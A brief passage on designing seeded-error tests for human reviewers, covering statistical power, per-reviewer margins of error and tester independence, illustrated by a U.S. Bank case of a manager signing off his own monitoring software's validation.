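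A test with 200 seeded errors is just large enough to detect a fall in the share caught from 70% to 60% across the whole team. If five reviewers split the test, each gets 40 errors, and the margin of error is about 14 percentage points, which is too wide to judge one person. Someone who doesn't manage the queue should run the test. At U.S. Bank, the manager of the monitoring software wrote its "validation" himself and asked a colleague to sign it, assuring the colleague that signing didn't mean he was validating anything.
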